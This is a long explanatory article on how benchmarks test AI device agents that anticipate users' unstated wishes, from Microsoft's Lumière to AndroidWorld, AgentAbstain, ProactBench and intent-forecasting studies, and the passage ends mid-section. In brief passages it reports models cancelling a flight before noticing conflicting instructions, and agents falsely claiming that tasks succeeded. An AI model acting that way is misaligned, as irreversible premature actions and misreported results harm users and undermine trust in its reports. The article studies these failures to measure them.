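# Testing whether AI device agents can anticipate what a user wants and suggest it unasked

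## What it means for a device agent to suggest a task unasked

A device agent is an AI system that can read the screen of a phone or computer and operate its apps by tapping, typing and scrolling as a person would. Most device agents are reactive, meaning they act only when the user gives them an instruction. A proactive agent decides for itself whether to offer or start a task. It follows what happens on the device and tries to guess the user's latent intent, which is a task the user wants or would want done but has not stated. It may then make a suggestion, a proposal to do a specific task that nobody has requested. In 2025 and 2026 researchers built several benchmarks, standard sets of test cases with a scoring rule, to measure how well agents guess latent intents and judge when to keep quiet.

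How well an agent can guess what a user wants depends on what it can see. Screenshots are the most common input. A sequence of screenshots or a log of actions that records what a user did is called a trajectory. Many agents also read interface text, meaning the labels and text fields that the operating system keeps for each screen. Notifications, the time of day, the phone's location, records of past activity and a user profile, which is a short description of the person's preferences and circumstances, can also help. Commercial products combine several of these. Google's Proactive Assistance, a feature of its Pixel phones, uses on-screen content, notifications and data from selected apps such as Messages, Gmail and Calendar, according to Android Authority's pre-release preview, *Here's your first look at Google's upcoming 'Proactive Assistance' feature for Gemini* (2026). Kerns (2026) reports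 in *Pixel 11's At a Glance wants to tell you what's good* that the Pixel 11 can use location data to detect that its owner has walked into a restaurant, and then point to what Google Maps users think of the dishes. In a store, it can bring up the right loyalty card.

### A dinner in a chat

Suppose Ben messages his friend Ana that he'd like to try the new restaurant by the station, and Ana replies that Saturday at seven suits her. A proactive agent on Ana's phone can read both messages and her calendar, which is empty that evening. It could offer to book a table for two, add the dinner to her calendar, or do both.

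The agent could also say nothing, and that may well be right. Perhaps Ben always does the booking, the restaurant takes no reservations, or Ana is being polite about a plan she expects to fall through. The screen may not show which of these is true, and a person reading over Ana's shoulder would also be guessing.

Google advertises almost exactly this case in *7 can’t-miss updates from our Pixel 11 launch*. The phone's owner is texting about dinner while rushing out of the door, and a prompt appears with an offer to "lock down your reservation with just a tap". Google also promises suggestions to save events to Calendar and locations to Maps. On the screen, a suggestion is usually a small card or notification with a line of text, which the user can tap or ignore.

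### The two tasks in symbols

The formal difference between the two kinds of agent comes from Chai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PIRA-Bench*, a benchmark for proactive agents. They describe a reactive agent as one that picks its next action like this:

aₜ ~ π(a | sₜ, I, Hₜ)

Here sₜ is the screenshot at step t, I is the user's instruction, and Hₜ is the history of earlier screens and actions. The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to each possible action a, and the agent draws its action aₜ from those probabilities. In Ana's case, the instruction I might be "book a table for two on Saturday at seven", and the actions would be the taps that open the restaurant's page, pick the hour and confirm. Without I, the policy has no goal, so the agent does nothing.

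A proactive agent has a different job:

G* = f(T, P) = arg max over G of Pr(G | T, P)

T is the trajectory, a series of screenshots s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that the device captured while the user was using it, and P is her profile. G is a set of intents, each a written instruction, and the agent must find the most probable set, G*, given T and P. A proactive agent therefore has to write the instructions that a reactive agent would receive from the user.

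Under this definition, the set may be empty, as when the screenshots show only aimless scrolling and the right answer is no intent. The right answer can also differ between users with the same screens. Chai and colleagues give the example of a housing search, where the agent should recommend expensive property to a wealthy user and cheap rentals to a student.

The definition from Chai and colleagues covers intents that a user is highly likely to "execute or desire next", but doing something and wanting it done are different. Ana may be almost certain to book the table without wanting help with it, and she may be glad of a calendar entry that she would be very unlikely to make herself.

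The most probable set is also not always the best thing to suggest. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Ana wants nothing done, a 35% chance that she wants only a table booked, and a 25% chance that she wants a table and a calendar entry. The most probable set is the empty one, so an agent that follows the formula stays silent, even though there is a 60% chance that she wants a table. Whether the agent should offer to book one depends on how much a needless card would annoy her and how much trouble a useful one would save, and the formula includes neither quantity.

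### Four decisions in one suggestion

Before a card appears on Ana's phone, the agent has decided whether to suggest something, what to suggest, when to suggest it and how far to go. It can get any one of these wrong and the others right.

The agent should speak only if Ana wants help, which is a separate question from what she plans to do. If Ben does the booking, the agent shouldn't mention the dinner, however well it understands the plan. When it does make a suggestion, the details have to be right. If the plan is dinner for two at seven, offering to book a table for four at eight is a nuisance. If Ben has just written that his sister is coming along, the agent should suggest a table for three.

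A correct suggestion can still come at the wrong time. If the card appears after Ben names the restaurant but before Ana answers, it is premature, and perhaps even embarrassing if she was about to decline. Ten minutes later, she may have opened the booking app herself and no longer need the card.

Agents can also differ in how much they do without permission. An agent could show Ana a line of text, open the booking form with the details filled in and leave the last tap to her, or make the booking and tell her afterwards. Mistakes quickly become more serious as the agent does more. Ana can dismiss a wrong suggestion in a second, but she would have to make a phone call to undo a wrong booking and might be charged a cancellation fee.

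The formula in *PIRA-Bench* covers what the agent suggests and, through the empty set, its choice to say nothing. It has no term for timing; the test's builder chooses the screenshot sₙ where the trajectory stops. It also has no term for how far the agent acts, because the agent only outputs a sentence and never makes the booking. To cover timing, a test needs more than one decision point in the same conversation, where a decision point is a moment at which the agent must suggest, act or stay silent.

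### From Lumière to language models

Researchers were already studying some of these decisions separately in the 1990s. In 1993 Microsoft Research began Lumière, a project to infer what users of office software needed from their actions on the screen. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes the first trial with people. The researchers gave people with varying skill in the Excel spreadsheet program a set of tasks and told them that an experimental help system would track their work and occasionally guess how to help. The advice actually came from human experts in another room, who watched a copy of the screen and typed suggestions without knowing what the tasks were.

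The experts could identify users' goals, but they were usually unsure of them and sometimes worked them out only after a period of confusion. When the experts guessed wrong, users took the advice seriously and began experimenting with the features it mentioned. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more of the same advice. This matters for any later test that counts accepted suggestions, because following a suggestion doesn't show that the user wanted it. With practice, the experts gave less advice and phrased it conditionally.

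The Excel prototype replaced the experts with a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by conditional probabilities. Its evidence included a search through several menus, an attempt to undo a command, and a sudden pause after a burst of activity. The network allowed for the possibility that a user who paused was stuck or had been distracted by something unrelated to the spreadsheet. From such signs, the program computed a probability for each of about 40 problems the user might have. It also computed the probability that the user would like help at that moment, so it had separate estimates for what to propose and whether to propose it.

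The second estimate controlled interruptions. A small help window opened only when that probability passed a threshold set by the user. *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's own history of the project, describes a slider that ran from "bother me less" to "bother me more", and a window that closed with the words "Sorry for the Bother" if the user ignored it. The team also experimented with weighing the costs and benefits of an interruption, an approach Horvitz (1999) developed further in a set of principles for assistants that share the initiative with their users.

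Little of this reached customers. The Office Assistant, the animated helper best known as a paperclip, shipped with Office '97 in January 1997. It covered far more user goals than the prototype, up to thousands in each application, but it considered only the most recent actions and kept no lasting profile of the user. Microsoft also left out the automatic offer of help based on the likelihood that the user needed it, so the Bayesian part worked only when the user asked for assistance. A simpler system of rules for showing tips brought the character forward uninvited, and Horvitz writes that the researchers had worried it would distract people. The product became notorious for interrupting, but it had shipped without the component meant to govern interruptions. Horvitz plainly hoped that the slider and the threshold would have rescued it, but he was an inventor of the part Microsoft dropped,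 and he reports no comparison of the two designs with real customers.

Lumière also had limited information about what users were doing. The researchers needed a specially instrumented version of Excel to record menu visits and mouse actions. Experts supplied the probabilities, and the early models mostly did not account for the meaning of a document's contents. Such a system could detect that Ana had stopped typing, but not that she had just agreed to dinner.

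Multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text, can interpret a screenshot from an app that nobody has adapted for them and write their suggestions in ordinary sentences. The device agents built on these models were at first mostly reactive. Chai and colleagues describe two well-known agents, UI-TARS and UI-Venus, as passive executors that need careful instructions. They see a move toward proactive agents in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. OpenClaw keeps its memory between sessions and can manage a calendar or summarize messages in the background without a new prompt.

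This freedom makes the agents harder to test. Lumière's Excel model covered about 40 problems that its designers had listed, so an examiner could have checked its guesses against the list. A language model that reads Ana's chat can offer to reserve a table, look up the menu, remind her on Saturday afternoon or ask Ben whether he has already booked. It can word each offer in many ways, and somebody has to decide which offers count as correct.

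### Assistants in use in late 2026

Google's phones come closest to the agent in the dinner example. Magic Cue, which arrived with the Pixel 10, suggests information or an action while the owner is replying to a message. Google promises in *9 ways AI makes Pixel 10 our most helpful phone yet* that "it won't disturb you" if it finds nothing relevant. The Pixel 11 followed in August 2026 with the broader Proactive Assistance. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google gets ready to kill off Pixel 10 Magic Cue*, found notices in unreleased app code suggesting that Magic Cue will end in December 2027. OpenAI launched its dots in September 2026 and opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and works through connected apps, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. In an example from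 OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots do not yet watch the phone's screen for chances to help. Mehta and AssembleDebug (2026), in *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini’s job on Android*, found screen reading for ChatGPT only in unreleased code, where it is used to answer the user's own questions. Meta's Muse and the startup Instinct also send users unprompted nudges, according to Siegler (2026) in *Profoundly Proactive*. Siegler likes the nudges but expects people to switch off any assistant that sends too many.

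## Why benchmarks that give the agent a command miss this ability

Most benchmarks for device agents give the agent written commands and score it by how many it carries out. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), the best known of them, has 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. By late 2026 the best agents could complete nearly all of them. Their scores don't show whether they could have worked out what to do without being told.

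### How AndroidWorld works

Every task in AndroidWorld is a command with blanks, such as a request to text a certain message to a certain number. The test software fills in the blanks at random, sets up a simulated Pixel 6 phone and passes the command to the agent. The agent taps and types until it reports that it has finished or runs out of steps. A program then checks the state of the phone, for example by searching the messaging database for the right words sent to the right number. The agent may take any route, because only the end state counts. Some commands have two parts worth half a mark each, such as turning on Wi-Fi and opening a particular app.

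This measures how well an agent carries out orders without anyone having to judge whether an answer was good enough, and the random blanks stop the agent from memorizing solutions.

In 2024 the best agent that Rawles and colleagues tried completed 30.6% of the tasks, against 80% for people. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* that the public leaderboard listed five systems at 100% on November 9, 2026. Their own system, Minitap, divides the work among five language-model agents. Over three runs, each with new values filled into the tasks' blanks, it completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and solved 94% of them all three times. The software around the model matters a good deal. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their own agent, Coati, completed 86.5% of the tasks, its closest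 rival 77.6%, and the other two about 59% each.

Scores on harder tests of the same kind are rising too. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *MobileWorld* as a successor to AndroidWorld because agents were already scoring above 90% on AndroidWorld. MobileWorld's tasks take about twice as many steps, and 62% of them involve more than one app. On the 116 tasks that need only screen operation, the best score in December 2025 was 55.6%. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 82.1% on the same tasks in July 2026, with the same limit of 50 steps.

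### The goal comes with the command

Ying and colleagues write the goal as g. Like the instruction I in the formula for a reactive agent, it comes from outside and stays the same throughout the task. An AndroidWorld score therefore estimates

Pr(task completed | g)

and carries no information about whether the agent could have found g for itself, for instance from Ana's chat with Ben.

MobileWorld is a partial exception. For 45 of its 201 tasks, annotators wrote a complete command, such as one to email "Hello" to Kevin at a given address. They then deleted a necessary detail, in this case the address, and checked that it appeared nowhere on the phone. The agent can ask a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and has the missing detail. In the 2025 results, an agent built on GPT-5 completed 62.2% of these tasks, and one built on Gemini 3 Pro completed 24.4%.

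Kong and colleagues also score the quality of the questions. A task earns a full point if the agent completes it after one question, half a point after two, and nothing if the agent fails. They divide the total points by the sum of 45 and the number of other tasks in which the agent asked something, so needless questions lower the score.

Kong and colleagues call this asking proactive, and the agent does have to notice something that the user left out. But the command already specifies an email, its recipient and its text, so the agent can find the gap just by trying to fill in the address line. Ana's chat has no such blank for the agent to find. Someone who has just asked for an email also expects a question about the address, whereas "Would you like me to do anything about dinner?" is an interruption.

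### Every case calls for action

AndroidWorld has hardly any tasks in which the agent should leave the phone as it is. A few commands only require it to confirm a setting, such as Wi-Fi being on, but even then the user has asked for something. An agent that offered help at every opportunity would not lose points, because the user wants help in every task. A test needs silence cases, in which the right response is to suggest nothing, to detect such an agent.

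Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, did test restraint, but with agents that call software tools instead of operating a screen. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent should do what the user asks. The other task is almost identical, but one change makes it a bad idea to carry out the request: a missing detail, a broken tool, or two conflicting instructions. The agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

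The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the cases that called for action and 59.1% of those that called for restraint. A model that completed one half of a pair was no more likely to hold back in the other half (the average correlation was −0.10). This is good evidence against treating a high AndroidWorld score as a sign of restraint.

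AgentAbstain is weaker evidence about whether an agent can stay silent when it should. Every case starts with a request that the agent must decline because something is wrong with it. To pass, the agent has to say that it is declining or ask for clarification. In 17.8% of the restraint runs, the agent avoided the mistaken action but never said so, and Liu and colleagues count those runs as failures. In a silence case, however, the agent should show nothing, not even an explanation. If Ben has already booked, for example, Ana does not want a card telling her why the agent is not suggesting a booking.

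### A phone with no past and a fixed starting time

AndroidWorld resets the phone before every task and sets its clock to 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 34 commercial apps, with each app's history cleared by hand before every run. Both benchmarks do this so that agents face the same conditions, but it leaves nothing for an agent to learn about the owner. If Ana books the same restaurant on the last Friday of every month, a proactive agent could learn the habit and offer to make the booking, but not on a phone that returns to the same Sunday afternoon before every task.

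Some command-based tests do include some kind of history. MobileWorld's phone comes loaded with messages, emails and calendar entries, generated with language models or taken from the internet, but the agent uses them to look things up for a task it has already been given. Ying and colleagues gave Coati a memory, which cut a repeated route through an unfamiliar app from 18.5 steps to between six and seven. They had to show this outside AndroidWorld, because its tasks are short first visits. Coati's memory is also about how to get around an app, so it could cover every menu in the booking app without including the fact that Ana likes to eat at seven.

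The command also tells the agent when to start, so a test that begins with one can't measure whether the agent would make a suggestion too early. Timing can still matter during the task. In 97 of the AgentAbstain pairs, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has started, and agents often notice it too late. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Stopping a task in time is useful, but it is a different skill from choosing when to offer one.

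### Is a proactive test a command in disguise?

A skeptic could object that tests of proactive agents also give the agent a command. Language models do nothing until somebody prompts them, so a tester who wants suggestions has to ask for them. For example, the tester might show a model ten screenshots and write "propose what this user wants next". If that instruction takes the place of I in the reactive formula, the supposedly proactive agent is a reactive agent that has been told to make suggestions.

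The skeptic is right about the sentence's form, but the conclusion doesn't follow for all four decisions an agent has to make. The test still measures whether the agent can find the goal, because the sentence is the same in every test case and can't indicate which goal is correct in any one of them. A model that receives it along with Ana's chat must still get the restaurant, the day and the number of people from the screen, whereas an AndroidWorld command supplies all of that.

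Benchmarks that give the agent a command don't test initiative, because the prompt already signals that it is time to make a suggestion and that there is one to make. A model that would never have volunteered anything can therefore score as well as one that would have made the suggestion unprompted.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) is a chatbot test designed around this problem. Its 198 conversations contain 624 points at which the user has implied a need without stating it. At each point, before the chatbot replied, a separate model wrote a rubric with criteria for passing, partly passing and failing. The chatbot receives only the conversation, not the rubric, and isn't told that the test is about proactivity. If it had the rubric, it could follow the criteria, and the test would again measure how well it follows instructions.

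In one example, a user who is preparing an event signs off by mentioning that she will load her hatchback after work tomorrow. A helpful reply advises her to pack in reverse order of installation, so that the things she needs first come out first, whereas just wishing her a safe drive adds nothing. At such sign-offs, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.5, passed 37.2% of the time, and 14 models passed less than 20%. GPT-5.5 passed 75.4% of mid-conversation cases, where it had to combine several details.

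Results at the sign-offs also correlated only loosely with six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following. The average correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.80 and 0.86 for the two kinds of case earlier in the conversation. The 0.51 is a rough estimate from 16 models, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.71. Still, the correlation with general ability is weaker once the user has stopped asking for anything, as one would expect if initiative is partly a separate trait.

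Harfi and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rubrics for the sign-off cases and had it answer again. Human raters preferred the new replies in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. The researchers conclude that the poor results reflect "a behavioural default, not a capability ceiling". If they are right, the model can do the work but doesn't do it unprompted, so a test that shows it the task description can't measure whether it would act unasked.

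The experiment doesn't quite prove this. Each rubric used details from one specific conversation, so it was a much bigger hint than "propose what this user wants next". Some of the improvement may have come from pointing the model to the right detail. A better experiment would test the same model with no hint, with a general request for proactive help, and with the specific rubric. The difference between the first two results would show how much a general request increases the model's initiative.

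Rewording the prompt won't solve the problem, because even "Is there anything this user might like?" prompts the model to look for a suggestion. Longer trajectories and fuller user profiles may help the model find the goal, but they don't test whether it would look for one unasked.

Cases where the agent should stay silent help much more if the prompt allows silence and is the same in every case, because the model then has to decide whether there is anything to propose. Testers could also use pairs like those in AgentAbstain, showing the same chat twice but with Ben writing "I'll book" in one version. An agent that always offered to book a table would score zero. Testers could also put many decision points in one trajectory so that the prompt doesn't reveal when to make a suggestion.

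Hiding the purpose of the test, as Harfi and colleagues do, goes further, but it suits a chatbot better than a phone. A chatbot has to reply to every message, so the tester can see what it adds unasked. For the same reason, ProactBench can't test whether a model stays quiet when it should. Its judge also grades only the replies where there was a need to address. A device agent would not run without a request or a standing instruction. The nearest equivalent would be to give it an unrelated job, such as changing the chat's ringtone, and see whether it mentions the reservation.

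A commercial assistant always has a standing instruction from its developer. Testing it with that instruction is fair because customers use it that way. The skeptic's objection is decisive only when a tester prompts a bare model for a suggestion and then credits the model with initiative.

### What command-based tests still measure

Once Ana taps the card, the agent has a command like any other and must carry it out. For a suggestion that she accepts, the chance of a useful result is roughly

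Pr(right suggestion) × Pr(task completed | right suggestion)

Command-based tests estimate how often an agent completes the tasks it is given. If an agent makes the right suggestion 30% of the time and completes 98% of its tasks, Ana gets what she wanted in about 29% of cases. Completing every task would add less than one percentage point, so better suggestions would help far more.

That calculation depends on the agent doing as well on a real phone as it does on AndroidWorld. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes an agent that completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks but only 42.0% in a test on physical phones. The tasks were different too, so the hardware may not explain the drop. At a 42% success rate, though, Ana's chance of a useful result would fall to about 13%.

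A proactive agent will also often have to start in the middle of a task, perhaps with a booking form that Ana has half filled in with the wrong date. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) note that most episodes in command-based benchmarks start from the home screen. They restored phones to the point just after an agent's first mistake and had other agents take over. On 80 such cases, Gemini Flash 3.0 completed 27.5% of the tasks, compared with 40.0% from a clean start. With a framework called MobileRun around the same model, the figures were 67.5% and 78.8%.

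The agent must also report accurately what it did. Coati checks the phone for evidence that a task is complete before reporting it done, which cut its false claims of success by about a third. A user who gave a command may well be watching the screen and notice a failure. Ana only tapped a card and put her phone away, so she might not learn that the booking failed until she got to the restaurant.

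## What is being guessed: the present task, the next action or a welcome offer

A test that gives the agent no command still needs a reference answer, the intent or action that the benchmark counts as correct. Researchers usually call this the user's "intent", but they use the word for three different things. Sometimes it means the task the user is already doing, which the agent has to recognize, or what she will do next, which the agent has to forecast. It can also mean a task she would welcome help with, even if she would never have done it herself.

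The answers can all differ, as in these three moments on Ana's phone:

| What Ana is doing | Present task | Next action | Welcome offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to dinner with Ben | Arranging dinner for Saturday at seven | Going back to a news article | Booking a table for two |
| Paying for a flight to Japan in June | Buying a plane ticket | Typing in her card number | Renewing her passport, which expires in May |
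| Watching short videos in bed | Passing the time | Scrolling to another video | None |

The prediction that Ana will keep scrolling is very likely to be right, but it is useless as a suggestion. If she hasn't noticed that her passport expires before her trip, she almost certainly won't renew it next, which is why she would want a reminder. A test that uses her next action as the reference answer would mark the scrolling prediction right and the passport reminder wrong.

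### Recognizing the task under way

Recognition has the longest history. Earlier programs combined observed actions, such as breaking eggs and mixing ingredients, into a goal, such as making an omelet. Many chose the goal from a list their designers had drawn up. In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2024) had language models write a description of the goal instead. They took their test cases from datasets that other researchers had made for reactive agents, where each entry pairs a command with a recording of somebody carrying it out. They reversed the task by giving the model the recording and having it write the command.

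Two people can describe the same task differently, so a description counts as a full match only if it and the reference answer satisfy each other. Task A satisfies task B if every reasonable way of doing A also does B. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", but not the other way round, so that pair is only a partial match. Finding a large dining table and finding one for 10 to 12 people match fully if the website treats them as the same size.

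Two people who didn't know the datasets wrote descriptions that matched for 80% of the web recordings and 76% of the Android ones. The best models at the time matched 58% and 59%. Some of the human misses were unavoidable. For example, when the command was to turn on Wi-Fi and it was already on, the recording didn't show the user switching anything, so people reasonably guessed that the user wanted to see the settings.

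Small models can now do this too. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) split the job into two steps, aiming to run it on a phone. The first step summarizes each screen and tap, and the second turns the summaries into a statement of the goal. To score the statement, they break it and the reference answer into separate facts, such as that the user is booking a flight, that it goes to Los Angeles and that it leaves on Friday. Precision is the share of the model's facts that appear in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's facts that the model found, and the F1 score combines the two. On web tasks, the small model scored 0.752 and the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, working in one step, scored 0.730. Repeated scoring of the same output varies with a standard deviation of 0.016, so the result is close to a tie, but Gemini 1.5 Pro costs over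 30 times as much per token.

Both teams give their models hindsight, because the recordings run to the end of the task and the small model also sees the next screen when it summarizes the current one. A recording of Ana's dinner booking would end at the restaurant's confirmation page, too late for the agent to help with the booking. Berkovitch and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their opening example, a user books a flight and an ideal agent then suggests a hotel for the same dates. However, they test only whether the model recognizes the flight booking, and "book a hotel" would count as a wrong answer.

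Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *FC-MIR*, tested recognition and suggestion with the same model, Doubao-1.5-vision-pro, on recordings from Chinese phone apps. Four experts scored its output on 30 recordings, giving zero, one or two points for each criterion. Its summaries of what the user had done earned between 90% and 98% of the available points. Its suggestions for what to do next scored nearly as well on relevance (90%), clarity (94%) and feasibility (91%). But they scored 59% on usefulness, defined as whether the user would adopt the suggestion, and 53% on novelty. Its suggestions for what to search for scored higher on usefulness (80%) and novelty (74%).

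So a model can describe what a user has done almost perfectly and still propose things that she probably doesn't want. The exact figures deserve little weight, though, because the experts were guessing what users would want, and they disagreed badly. Out of 120 possible points for usefulness, one expert gave 96 and another gave 48.

The prompt also caused part of the trouble. In one recording, the user searches a shopping app for Bosideng men's down jackets costing up to 1,000 yuan. The model suggests looking for the same jackets in a different shopping app or a second-hand marketplace. Yang and colleagues fault it for turning to other apps instead of suggesting narrower filters in the open one. But their prompt prohibited operations within the current page and gave cross-app operations as an example of what to propose. The ban itself makes sense because it rules out suggestions such as tapping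 the "buy" button on the current page, which may often be the best forecast of the user's next action but which the user can easily do without help.

Yang and colleagues also found that better summaries went with better suggestions, and in later experiments they used the quality of the summaries to stand in for the quality of the suggestions. Their fitted line is

Y = 0.4668X + 3.4225

where X is the summary's score and Y is the suggestion's. If both run from 0 to 10, as five criteria worth two points each would imply, the model's average summary (about 9.4) predicts a suggestion score of 7.8, and a perfect summary predicts 8.1. Recognition matters a great deal when it is poor. With only the last screenshot to go on, the model's suggestions earned 16 of 40 points for usefulness, compared with 30 when it saw a sequence of screenshots. Once the model has recognized the task, however, recognizing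 it better adds very little.

### Forecasting the next two minutes

Forecasts are easier to score than suggestions because the user's later actions show whether a forecast was right. A researcher can record what somebody does, hide the last part and test whether a model predicts it. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein et al., 2026) applies this method to four weeks of ordinary phone use by 20 people. The recordings, from March and April 2021, contain 1.9 million screenshots and cover 1,837 hours of screen time.

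That was too much to label by hand, so the researchers built a pipeline called NAPsack. On a computer, NAPsack records clicks, scrolling and keystrokes, groups them into short bursts and keeps the screenshots from just before and after each burst. It sends the screenshots in batches of up to 60 to a model that can read images, and the model writes a line for each action, such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar." The phone recordings didn't include taps or keystrokes, so NAPsack could only discard near-identical screenshots and caption the rest. The pipeline produced 359,219 labeled actions, each covering about 15 seconds.

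To check the labels, two of the researchers wrote 354 descriptions of what happened in three ten-minute computer sessions. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, then rated how closely NAPsack's list of actions matched theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1. NAPsack's labels scored 0.70 when it had the clicks and keystrokes and 0.60 when it had only the screenshots, as on the phones.

In the forecasting test, a model receives 16 past events and must list the next 8. Each event covers 15 seconds, so the model uses about four minutes of history to forecast roughly the next two minutes.

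Four minutes reveal little about a person's habits, so Shaikh and colleagues gave their own model, LongNAP, a searchable memory. LongNAP first writes a short note on what the user seems to be doing and uses it as a search query. The search returns older events and notes about the same user, and LongNAP revises its guess before listing the eight actions. In one example, a researcher has just read the reviews of a paper she co-wrote. LongNAP first guesses that she may revise the paper. Its memory contains notes that she puts off writing and delegates work over the chat program Slack, so it predicts that she will look through her dashboard of experiments, open Slack and message her coauthors about what still needs doing.

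During training, LongNAP makes four attempts at each forecast, and the judge compares them with what the user did. Reinforcement learning then makes the better attempts more likely, and the note behind the best one goes into the memory. Each of the 20 users had a separate model, trained on the first two weeks of data. The third week was used to choose the best version and the fourth to test it.

LongNAP scored 0.38 on average, compared with 0.27 for the best prompted model, Gemini 3.0 Flash with relevant past events added to its prompt. The small open model on which LongNAP is built scored 0.21 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Shaikh and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 or more as mostly correct, and 17.1% of LongNAP's forecasts reached it. To estimate confidence, they also drew 20 forecasts for each moment and measured how closely these agreed. Among the most confident tenth,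 25.9% reached 0.5. A shared version of LongNAP averaged about 0.26 for people whose data it wasn't trained on, barely ahead of Gemini's 0.23.

A score of 1.0 is not a realistic target, so these scores are less poor than they look. The same judge gave only 0.60 to NAPsack's descriptions of actions, even though NAPsack had already seen the screenshots, but those actions were on computers. A more serious worry is that this judge was also used to train LongNAP, so the model could have learned the judge's quirks. To check this, two of the authors looked at 300 pairs of forecasts from different methods and chose the one in each pair that was closer to what happened. They chose LongNAP's forecast in 79% of the pairs that included one. Independent raters would have been better, but a margin that wide makes it unlikely that quirks explain the result. The raters judged only accuracy, not whether the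 user would have wanted help.

In one published example, a forecast that scored low for predicting the user's next actions is at least as useful to an assistant as one that scored high. The user is looking at a map of properties and taps eight price pins in a row. A model predicted that she would scroll through the map, open a marker, set a price filter and look at rental listings, and the judge gave this 0.20. To illustrate a high score, the researchers wrote a list in which she taps one pin after another, and it got 0.78. Both lists show that she is looking for a home, and the first includes a price filter, which she might be glad to have set for her.

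The most predictable users are not obviously the ones with the most to gain. The two highest scores were both 0.46, and one was for a user who used the phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. Even Gemini reached 0.42 on this user. An agent can easily predict that such a person will press "Next", but offering to fill in the survey would defeat its purpose, which is to collect the person's own answers.

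Shaikh and colleagues raise the related problem that a habitual procrastinator may not want a model that helps them procrastinate. This matters in practice because they have also released SleepWalk, a simple assistant that passes LongNAP's forecasts to an agent that carries them out on a computer.

### From a forecast to a finished task

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) forecasts whole tasks, such as "Order a no-ice Starbucks Latte via Meituan" (a delivery app), instead of taps and scrolls. Whole tasks suit an assistant better because a user can hand over a coffee order more easily than a swipe.

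Their agent first divides a stream of taps into separate tasks and names each one. It then predicts the next task from a list of earlier tasks, the time and a profile of the user. If the user accepts the prediction, the agent carries out the task, using a recording of the most similar earlier task as a guide.

The real data came from a smartphone manufacturer, which recorded 90 participants in March and April 2024. Whenever participants switched apps, a box appeared where they briefly described what they were using the app for. This produced 13,149 intentions, each with the actions that went with it. These reference answers are more trustworthy than captions a model wrote afterwards, because the participants stated their own aims.

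But they make up only 18% of the benchmark's 72,511 intentions. Language models generated the rest. One model wrote a profile of each participant from their history, and others invented more people. Models then made up sequences of phone tasks to fit the real profiles (17,678 intentions) and the invented ones (41,684), and the device agent UI-TARS carried out each task on simulated phones. Two automatic checks removed about a fifth of this material because the tasks didn't fit the profile or the agent seemed not to have finished. Ten students rated the realism of a small sample on a five-point scale and gave the real intentions 4.19 and those of invented people 3.55. All the test cases are real, so the generated data can affect what a model learns but not the answers Yan and colleagues mark it against.

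After training, the best models divided the taps into tasks without error, though their descriptions of the tasks tended to be vaguer than the participants' own. Forecasting the next task was harder. The best trained model named the right category, out of about 120, in 54.2% of cases, and the best untrained one in 48.5%. The untrained models included old ones such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so current models might well do better. The best trained model's accuracy fell to 43.6% for ten people whose data it had not trained on.

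Forecasting depended heavily on recognizing the tasks. When Yan and colleagues had one trained model predict from descriptions of the individual actions, without first naming the tasks, its accuracy dropped from 50% to 8.5%, partly because the raw list of actions is very long.

With all three stages running, the best version completed the intended task 22.7% of the time. When the researchers replaced its forecast with the true next task, this rose to 47.6%. The earlier formula for a useful result, which multiplies the chance of a right suggestion by the chance of completing it, then gives a rough estimate of how often the forecast was good enough:

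0.227 / 0.476 ≈ 48%

The true figure is lower if the tasks that are easy to predict are also easy to carry out, which seems likely for routine tasks.

Yan and colleagues then had a model rate each forecast and discarded those with a confidence below 0.60. This left 40% of the forecasts, and the agent completed 29.4% of those. By subtraction, about 18% of the discarded forecasts would have succeeded, so the rating only weakly separates good forecasts from bad ones.

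The test also scores models on a different task from the one in the prompt. The prompt describes the model as an assistant that makes proactive suggestions and includes the instruction to "predict helpful intentions", but the reference answer is whatever the participant did next. If the participant checked the weather again, a model that predicted this would score higher than one that followed the prompt and suggested renewing a passport. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether real users find the suggestions useful.

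### How far forecasting accuracy measures helpfulness

As *Proactive Computing* (2026) puts it, "prediction alone is not equivalent to proactivity", and a little probability shows how much is missing. For a given task, let D mean that the user would do it anyway, and let W mean that she would welcome an offer to do it for her. Then

Pr(W) = Pr(D) × Pr(W | D) + Pr(not D) × Pr(W | not D)

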